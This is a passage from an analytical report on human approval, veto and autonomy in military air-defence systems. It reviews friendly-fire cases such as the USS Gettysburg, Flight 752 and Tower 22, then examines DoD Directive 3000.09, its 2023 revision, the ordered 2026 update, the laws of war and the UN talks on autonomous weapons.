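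According to the Jersey Evening Post, the Iranian crew could not reach its command centre and fired both missiles without a senior officer's approval. A few days after the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had had ten seconds to decide.

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority blamed the operator's mistaken identification and found that the airliner's crew had done nothing to cause the shootdown, according to Ahram Online's *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* quotes the report as saying that the safety measures failed because of an "unanticipated error" in identifying threats. This explanation is weak because the airliner shot down in 1988 and the aircraft lost to Patriot in 2003 had already shown that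 crews on alert misidentify aircraft. Planners who kept airliners flying past such crews should have expected the error.

According to Sunrise Radio, Ukraine rejected the final report as a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth. An Iranian authority wrote the report, and Iran's forces fired the missiles, so the account of the misaligned radar rests largely on Iran's word.

### USS Gettysburg

One night in December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen when it shot down an American F/A-18. Two jets were returning to the carrier, but the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew could not tell from the jets' course that they were friendly, because a jet landing on a carrier and a missile aimed at it both fly towards it.

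The Gettysburg fired at both jets within about a minute. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

Much of the equipment that could have identified the jets was working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the data link repeatedly dropped out and the IFF system failed intermittently in several ways. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar problems.

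Investigators still held the captain responsible, because "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). They judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it.

One of those levels was the captain's own crew. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. This is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, and persisting, when they think a superior is making a mistake.

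The crews were also out of practice at working together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. According to Air Force Times, the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk.

A person made the final decision, but human error only partly explains the shootdown. The Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships too. Since the incident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

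### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) announced the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

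Air defences can include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that specialists who studied images of the incident concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets.

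Central Command has not confirmed this. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the loss of the three jets to friendly fire without naming a weapon or a cause. The public record does not establish what the shooter knew or how long he or she had to decide.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* acknowledged that neither government had explained what happened, and no published evidence supports the headline's connection to AI. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired the missiles. Even that would not prove that the mistake was purely human, because the pilot may have been following a ground controller's instructions or a faulty track.

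### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired too readily, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark in the Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark did not fire at all. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran.

US forces had detected the aircraft about an hour earlier and knew it was Iraqi, but they misjudged what it would do. The aircraft turned towards the Stark several minutes before the attack, but the crew did not radio a challenge until shortly before the first missile hit. The ship's sensors gave the crew no useful warning of the missiles. A lookout saw the first one seconds before it struck.

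The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it could not fire automatically. Even with the gun switched on, the captain might have had to turn the ship to give it a clear view.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation found that the rules of engagement had allowed the Stark to warn the aircraft and then defend itself without waiting to be hit. The crew could see the aircraft but failed to act on it, and then did not detect the missiles in time. The Navy relieved the captain of command.

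The Stark's losses help explain the pressure on the captain of the Vincennes. Suppose he expected a fighter to kill 37 of his crew, and a mistaken shot to kill 290 people on an airliner. By the calculation used earlier for the depot, he should have fired only if he was at least 89 per cent sure the aircraft was hostile. Given the false reports he received, he may well have been that sure.

### Tower 22

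On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan. Officials' explanations changed as they learned more.

U.S. officials first attributed the failure to stop a deadly drone strike in Jordan to mistaken identification. The Nightly's *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* carries a New York Times report that the attacking drone arrived at the same time as a returning American one and that the defenders confused the two. By that account, a crew held fire to protect what it thought was a friendly aircraft.

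Within about a week, an initial military assessment pointed to a failure to detect the drone instead. US forces had probably not seen it, perhaps because it flew low, and the outpost had no air defence system able to shoot it down, according to *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, by Horton, Nakashima and Oakford. If that is right, there was no time to decide whether to fire, as at Port Shuaiba two years later.

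The later Army investigation found that the attack was most likely preventable and blamed complacency, indecisiveness and negligence, according to Iran Times' *Drone Attack That Killed 3 US Troops in Jordan* (2025). That morning, there were signs of a possible attack while most of the 350 troops slept. People could have decided to warn them to take shelter, which required no weapon.

Tower 22 had also asked for an air defence system, and Army Central, the headquarters for US soldiers in the region, had refused. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that soldiers at the outpost had struggled to detect or disable the small drones they saw nearby in the preceding months. Four officers faced disciplinary action. Responsible Statecraft saw contradictions in the findings, which fault the outpost's leaders for failing to "visualize risk". That criticism is hard to reconcile with their request for better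 defences.

### What a stop could have changed

A stop could have helped only in the cases where somebody fired:

| Case | Main failure | Stop that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Identification | A handover that showed the captain the recorded climb, or a fixed limit on firing into the air corridor |
| Flight 752 | Identification, after a crew misaligned the radar | A fixed limit that locked the launcher until a senior officer approved |
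| Gettysburg | Identification | A handover triggered by the failing IFF, or a veto from the crew or the carrier |
| Kuwait F-15Es | Identification, for unpublished reasons | Unclear |
| Stark | Action against the aircraft, then detection of the missiles | None |
| Tower 22 | Probably detection, and earlier preparation | None |

On the Vincennes, a person considered one target and gave the order, which is what approval mode is meant to provide. Another request for confirmation would have helped only if it had shown the captain information that differed from the crew's report. For example, a computer could have compared the label "attacking fighter" with the altitude record and displayed "Track is climbing, in civil air corridor" before accepting the order.

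A limit on firing into the corridor would have protected the Airbus even if nobody had read the message. But an enemy pilot could have used the same corridor to approach the ship. The Navy would have had to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk or keep its ships farther from the airliners' route.

According to Iran's account of the shootdown of Flight 752, the rules required the operator to get approval before firing, but nothing physically prevented a launch without it. A physical or electronic lock would have prevented the shot, but it would also have left the battery unable to fire at a real cruise missile while the link to headquarters was down. Grounding civilian flights would have made the loss of contact much less dangerous, because the crew's mistake could not then have killed a planeload of passengers.

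The depot's crew could also have caught the radar's 90-degree misalignment before anyone had to make a decision, by comparing its screen with the known position of one airliner. After a crew moves the battery, the system could block automatic fire and warn the operator against firing manually until the crew completes this check.

On the Gettysburg, the captain could have learned from a handover that the missing IFF reply proved little because the IFF equipment was failing. But the people on watch did not know about the fault, so the handover would have needed a reliable test of the equipment.

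A veto would have had to be very quick. Reports of a friendly fire incident reached the carrier's staff at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 11:26, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have prevented the shot at the second jet, and even a later one could have protected a third F/A-18, which the ship had targeted but did not fire on.

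It is less clear whether anyone tried to stop the second missile in flight. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", while the aircrew saw its motor burn out and the missile pass behind them. Neither description shows that a person on the ship intervened.

An extra human stop would at best have made no difference in the attacks on the Stark and Tower 22. A better remedy for the Stark would have been a rule requiring the crew to act when a military aircraft approached, for example by issuing an earlier warning, turning the ship to give the gun a clear view and changing the gun's setting. Tower 22 needed sensors and weapons before any rule about firing could matter.

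### Why these cases give no error rate

Three or four wrong shots by people and two by Patriot in 2003 do not show whether people or machines make more mistakes, partly because nobody has counted the correct decisions by either.

The crews' error rate depends on which decisions researchers count. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea. If 30 of them each examined 50 tracks a day for 100 days, their crews would have made 150,000 decisions, and two mistaken shots would be an error rate of one in 75,000. If researchers counted only tracks at which a captain had seriously considered firing, and there were 400 of those, the same two shots would be one in 200.

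Most correct decisions to hold fire leave no public record. The third F/A-18 near the Gettysburg is known only because the ship had fired at two others and investigators examined the whole night. The public account does not show whether somebody recognised the third jet or the shooting ended in time.

People and machines also decide different cases. Suppose the depot's computer handles 1,000 clear tracks and makes one mistake, while the operator handles 100 doubtful ones and makes five. The operator's error rate is 5 per cent and the computer's is 0.1 per cent, so the operator looks 50 times worse. But if the computer would have made 20 mistakes on the doubtful tracks, handing them to the operator prevented 15 mistakes.

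The Vincennes was in a gun battle, the Iranian crew had lost its link to headquarters, and the Gettysburg had just rejoined its group. A test of software on recordings from a quiet month would be much easier than any of these situations. But we also can't infer from three disasters how well crews decide on ordinary days.

It is also hard to separate people's mistakes from the machine's, because people used the machine's data to decide. On the Vincennes, the system had the correct altitude and people misreported it. On the Gettysburg, the crew had faulty equipment but also failed to use information they had. In Tehran, according to Iran, people misaligned the radar and then believed what it showed.

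Replacing the person with software would therefore have had a different effect in each case. At the Tehran battery, software using the same misaligned radar would also have shown the aircraft coming from the wrong direction. On the Vincennes, the result would have depended on the firing rule. The invented Aegis rule described earlier was for low-flying missiles and applies only below 100 metres, so software following it would not have fired on the Airbus, which was at about 3,000 metres. A rule against fighters would have needed to cover higher altitudes, and if it had relied on speed, course and missing replies to radio calls, the software might have fired.

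Counting only wrong shots would also make the crews that fire least look best, even when failing to fire was the mistake, as it was on the Stark.

A fairer comparison would give crews and software the same recordings, hide the software's labels from the crews, and count both wrong shots and the drones and missiles that got through. Researchers would need to know what every object was and include enough rare cases, such as an airliner near a battle or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The test would still leave out fear and the risk of being killed, which might make a real crew perform worse than one in a simulator but would not affect the software.

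## What military policy and law require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot. Its latest public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions that the armed forces must meet when they design, test, buy and use such weapons. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

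### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Class | Definition | Closest firing mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | Veto |
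| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself once somebody has activated it | Unsupervised |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The Ukrainian interceptor that flies itself after one click would therefore count as semi-autonomous.

A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type, such as all aircraft of one model. In the earlier case, an operator approves forty tracks with one click. Those tracks are arguably a specific group, so the system stays semi-autonomous. If the operator instead allows fire at any drone of a certain model, the system picks the individual targets and is therefore autonomous. The definition sets no minimum time for the operator's choice, so a quarter of a second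 per track could satisfy it.

Whether a system belongs to the middle class, operator-supervised, depends on its design, so a gun with a working override stays in that class even while its operator is looking elsewhere. The phrase "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" implies that the operator must have enough time to intervene, but the directive doesn't specify how many seconds that is or limit the number of tracks per person. The depot's battery in veto mode would therefore count as operator-supervised even in the 60-drone attack, when it would fire at least 20 shots that no one had checked.

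### What counts as appropriate human judgement

Above all, the directive requires that a weapon's design allow its users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary does not define "appropriate".

The requirement for human judgement applies to the use of force in general, so people can meet it before any target exists. Officials who review a new weapon must check that its design allows for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes". A commander exercises judgement over the use of force by writing a firing rule for an Aegis ship, checking it against local air routes and deciding when to activate it, even if nobody looks at the track that later matches the rule.

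This flexibility makes sense because some weapons leave people much less time to decide than others. The gun in the earlier example had six seconds to respond to a missile, so requiring a person to approve every shot would make it useless. The same requirement might be easy to meet for a weapon that searches for vehicles over several hours. But the wording also makes it hard to show that any given design falls short, because an operator's careful check and a rule written a week earlier could both count as appropriate.

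The armed forces also have more concrete duties. They must train operators, test systems against enemies who adapt, and build controls that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such controls might have helped in 2003, if Hawley is right that the officer who ordered the launchers made ready did not mean to fire.

### End the engagement or ask the operator

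The directive also requires systems to be designed to complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If a system cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

The first version of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a narrower rule that mentioned only time. It also required the system to "seek" the operator's input, which the 2023 version changed to "obtain". Under the older wording, a system could arguably ask for input, wait and then continue without an answer, but the newer wording requires an answer first. The 2023 version also loosened the standard for testing and training, which must now provide "sufficient confidence" that systems behave this way rather than "ensure" that they do.

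Designers still decide how the system detects that it has reached a limit, whether it then ends the engagement or requests the operator's permission to continue, and what it shows the operator. An interceptor drone that chases an attacker to the edge of its permitted zone can comply by turning back, which lets the attacker go, or by requesting permission to continue, which adds to the operator's queue. A gun cannot recall its shells, so its computer has to predict before firing whether they will stay inside the zone.

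The limits on time and area can be loose. A limit of ten minutes over a small patch of sea would comply, and so would one of a whole night over a long coast, if that is what the commander intended.

The limits do not automatically cover doubt about a target's identity. The rescue helicopter with the broken transponder was inside the zone at a permitted time and matched the firing rule, so a system that shot it down could have stayed within every limit. The directive allows, but does not require, designers to prevent this by making agreement between two sensors one of the "operational constraints", so that a disagreement would trigger a stop.

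### The exemption for saturation attacks

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapons do not need this review if they engage materiel (equipment) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must also be protecting an installation with personnel or a platform with people aboard. The depot's battery would qualify as long as people work at the depot.

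The exemption removes only the senior review. Designers must still follow the rule on limits and allow for human judgement, and the armed forces must still test the system and review its legality. Officials must also document why a system qualifies, and commanders need approval to use it for anything outside the exemption, such as firing an exempt gun at people.

Senior officials would review the weapon long before an attack, without reducing the crew's time to decide, so the speed of an attack explains why a gun might need to fire by itself but not why it should be exempt from review. There are better reasons for the exemption. The armed forces have used ship guns of this kind for decades and know them fairly well, senior officials have limited time, and in a war even a few months' delay in fielding a new defence could lead to deaths. However, the directive already lets the deputy secretary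 of defence waive the review in urgent cases.

It is unclear how much the review would catch. Reviewers are supposed to consider risks like the flaws that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, such as a missile profile broad enough to fit a Tornado. But the Army fielded Patriot even though its own tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks.

### What changed in 2023

The 2012 text had a similar exemption. These were the main changes for air defence:

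| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the design rule | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| When a system cannot keep to them | End the engagement or seek operator input | End the engagement or obtain operator input |
| Permitted targets in exempt defence | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Position of the exempt weapon | At the installation or on the platform it protects | May also be elsewhere, connected by a network |
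| Exempt defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not included | Included |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |

The change on lost communications may have little effect, because a weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails would no longer be semi-autonomous. The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels matters more, because it lets an operator-supervised gun on an uncrewed boat fire at drones or other equipment without the senior review. It also omits the conditions about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks.

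This extends the exemption to cases where the argument that firing saves lives is weakest. If nobody is aboard the boat, letting a drone hit it may kill no one, while a mistaken shot could kill a pilot. If only immediate deaths count, the gun should fire only when the target is certain to be a drone. The navy could reply that a crewless boat may carry the radar that protects a crewed ship, so losing it could cost lives later. That is true of some boats, but the exemption applies whether or not a boat protects a crewed ship.

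The 2012 text also did not allow the legal review to be waived in urgent cases. The 2023 paragraph on waivers drops this restriction, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every such weapon.

### "A human is always in the loop"

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an unnamed Pentagon official saying the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

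The directive contains no such requirement and does not use the phrase "in the loop". It defines weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator, and explains how officials can approve them.

The official's claim could be true in a narrow sense. A person decides when to switch a Phalanx to automatic, which is a critical decision, and the gun's computer might not count as AI because it follows fixed rules. But most listeners would probably take the claim to mean that a person approves each shot, and a Phalanx in automatic mode fires without that approval. Even if the claim is true of current practice, the Pentagon could change the practice without changing the directive.

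The same report suggests it is considering such a change. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without a public announcement. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from approval mode towards veto mode. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

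### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. As of early December, no revised text seemed to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

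The memorandum tells the defence secretary to keep the directive consistent with a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers", while making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that gives its operator a usable veto could meet that definition, so the definition does not require approval mode. The memorandum does not say what should happen to the design rule, the saturation exemption or the demand for appropriate human judgement.

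The memorandum also limits who may control a stop, because it requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. A manufacturer could still build a stop for the depot's crew, but it could not keep a remote stop for itself, even to deal with a dangerous software fault.

Analysts disagree about how far the definitions need to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the computer that ranks the depot's tracks would come under the directive's rules even if another company made the launcher. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update instead of new definitions.

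A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried revision. The letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or because of targets that AI recommends?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to make allies restrict US access to bases and airspace?
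3. How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates a system into killing friendly forces or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has it told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often does it brief them?
6. Which staff deal with civilian harm from these systems, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have its own?

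The second and third questions raise a danger that can't be measured by counting the drones and missiles that get through. An enemy may gain more from making a battery shoot down an airliner than from getting a drone past it, because the host government might respond to the loss of the airliner by expelling the battery. The designers would therefore have to test whether an attacker can provoke a wrong shot as well as whether a drone or missile can get through.

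Congress has dealt more with the Pentagon's procedures than with individual decisions to fire. Its defence act for 2026 includes a section titled *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2027 bill was not final in October 2026, so any provisions on human judgement could still change. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a section of the Senate committee's version that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority over operational testing. That section does not set a standard for human judgement. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth is also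 planning a similar command, which should begin work by October 2027.

### Faster approvals and weak follow-up

The Pentagon has also told officials to approve counter-drone systems faster, according to its announcement of a memo, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and an official who refuses a request must give reasons in writing. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

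The announcement says the memo does not change the rules for operating these systems, so it does not move any of them from approval to veto mode. Reusing a safety review can be sensible, but only if officials notice when a system's use has changed. A system that proved safe over an empty test range may not be safe beside an airport, even with the same software.

Officials do not always follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more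 than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo that carries less weight than the directive. But if nobody monitors a system in use, the Pentagon will struggle to tell whether a stop is working.

### How the laws of war apply

The laws of war apply to every weapon, whether or not a treaty mentions autonomy. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) lists the three duties that matter most here: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. Shots fired in defence count as attacks under these rules.

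Distinction means the depot's crew may fire at the forty drones but not at a civilian aircraft. The law sets no percentage for how sure a crew must be. In the earlier calculation, firing the hospital gun was the better choice once the chance that an object was hostile passed about 9 per cent, but that does not make the shot lawful. With a 91 per cent chance that the object is an air ambulance or other harmless aircraft, it is hard to see how the crew could claim to have distinguished it from a military target.

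The rule of distinction protects civilians, not an attacker's own forces, so the Patriot crews who shot down a British and an American jet did not break it simply by hitting the wrong aircraft. Protection against friendly fire comes mainly from military orders and policies such as Directive 3000.09. The directive counts any use of force against something commanders or operators did not intend to target as an "unintended engagement".

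If the target is a military one, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That harm includes damage from falling wreckage, so it matters whether the battery destroys a drone over the sea or over a crowded street. A computer can estimate where the wreckage will land, but a person has to decide how much civilian harm would be excessive. Planners can make some of these decisions beforehand, for example by forbidding fire over the street unless the drone is heading for somewhere even more crowded.

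Precautions include checking the target as far as is feasible. Saturation reduces what is feasible, because a crew with ten seconds cannot do a two-minute check. But it does not excuse planners who had weeks to close the airspace, obtain flight schedules and test the IFF equipment. By this standard, Iran's decision to let airliners fly past batteries that expected an attack is at least as troubling as the operator's mistake.

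The law also requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They can do so only if the system lets them intervene and the information reaches them in time. This is a strong argument for an override, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot.

### The Red Cross, other governments and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people and to restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

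The depot's battery would probably fall under the restrictions, because it fires at drones and its zone and hours are limited. But whether its behaviour counts as predictable would depend on tests. If its classifier mislabelled unfamiliar aircraft with high confidence, the battery might fall under the ban even though nobody had designed it to target people.

US policy uses some of the same tools, including limits on time, area and type of target. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the US directive does not. Such weapons do not qualify for the saturation exemption, so they need the senior review, after which officials can approve them.

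Other governments also avoid fixed rules on approval. British policy from 2022 rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. Ukraine, which has automated most of an interception, was among the countries that supported or were open to a new international agreement in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. That stance is compatible with its use of automation because its new interceptor drone attacks other drones and a person selects the target.

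The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it should be binding.

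The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the member states gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted it as a missed opportunity.

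In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution that called for negotiations. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so supporters could try to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. No single country could then veto the treaty, but it would not bind states that refused to join. The United States and Israel, two opponents of quick binding rules, operate some of the best-known automated air defences.

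### When a crewed aircraft looks like a missile

There is a good case for more lenient rules when a weapon fires at objects rather than people. A drone has no crew, so shooting down a correctly identified one kills nobody aboard. A computer can measure speed, height and course much more reliably than it can judge whether a person is a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender. The system usually defends one place, and people there may die if it fires too late.

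How lenient the rules are depends on what the designers intended the weapon to hit. But the Patriot shootdowns showed that a rule allowing automatic fire only at missiles does not protect a jet that the system has mislabelled as a missile.

Limiting the exemption to "materiel" does not solve this, because a crewed aircraft is also military equipment. A system designed to shoot down enemy bombers automatically could therefore qualify if it was operator-supervised and met the other conditions. The bomber's crew are lawful targets, but a system built to fire at crewed aircraft may confuse friendly crews with enemy ones, and jets with missiles.

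The risk depends largely on how many crewed aircraft fly within the weapon's reach. Suppose a ship's gun and a missile battery each misidentify and fire at one friendly flight in 20,000. If one friendly flight a day enters the gun's small zone, the gun would fire at a friendly aircraft about once in 55 years. If 200 a day enter the battery's much larger zone, the battery would do so about every 100 days. Both weapons might be defending the same base against the same drones, and both could be exempt from the senior review. The 2023 extension of the exemption to weapons located elsewhere on a network makes this difference more likely to matter, because those weapons may cover areas with more friendly aircraft.

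The Pentagon could limit the exemption to weapons that fire only at uncrewed targets and have passed tests on recordings that include friendly and civilian aircraft. The battery would then need the senior review if it could not reliably tell a descending jet from a missile. The review comes before fielding, so it would not slow the crew during an attack, but it could delay the purchase of a defence that a base already under attack needs. The deputy secretary could still waive the review in that case, knowingly accepting the risk to friendly aircraft.
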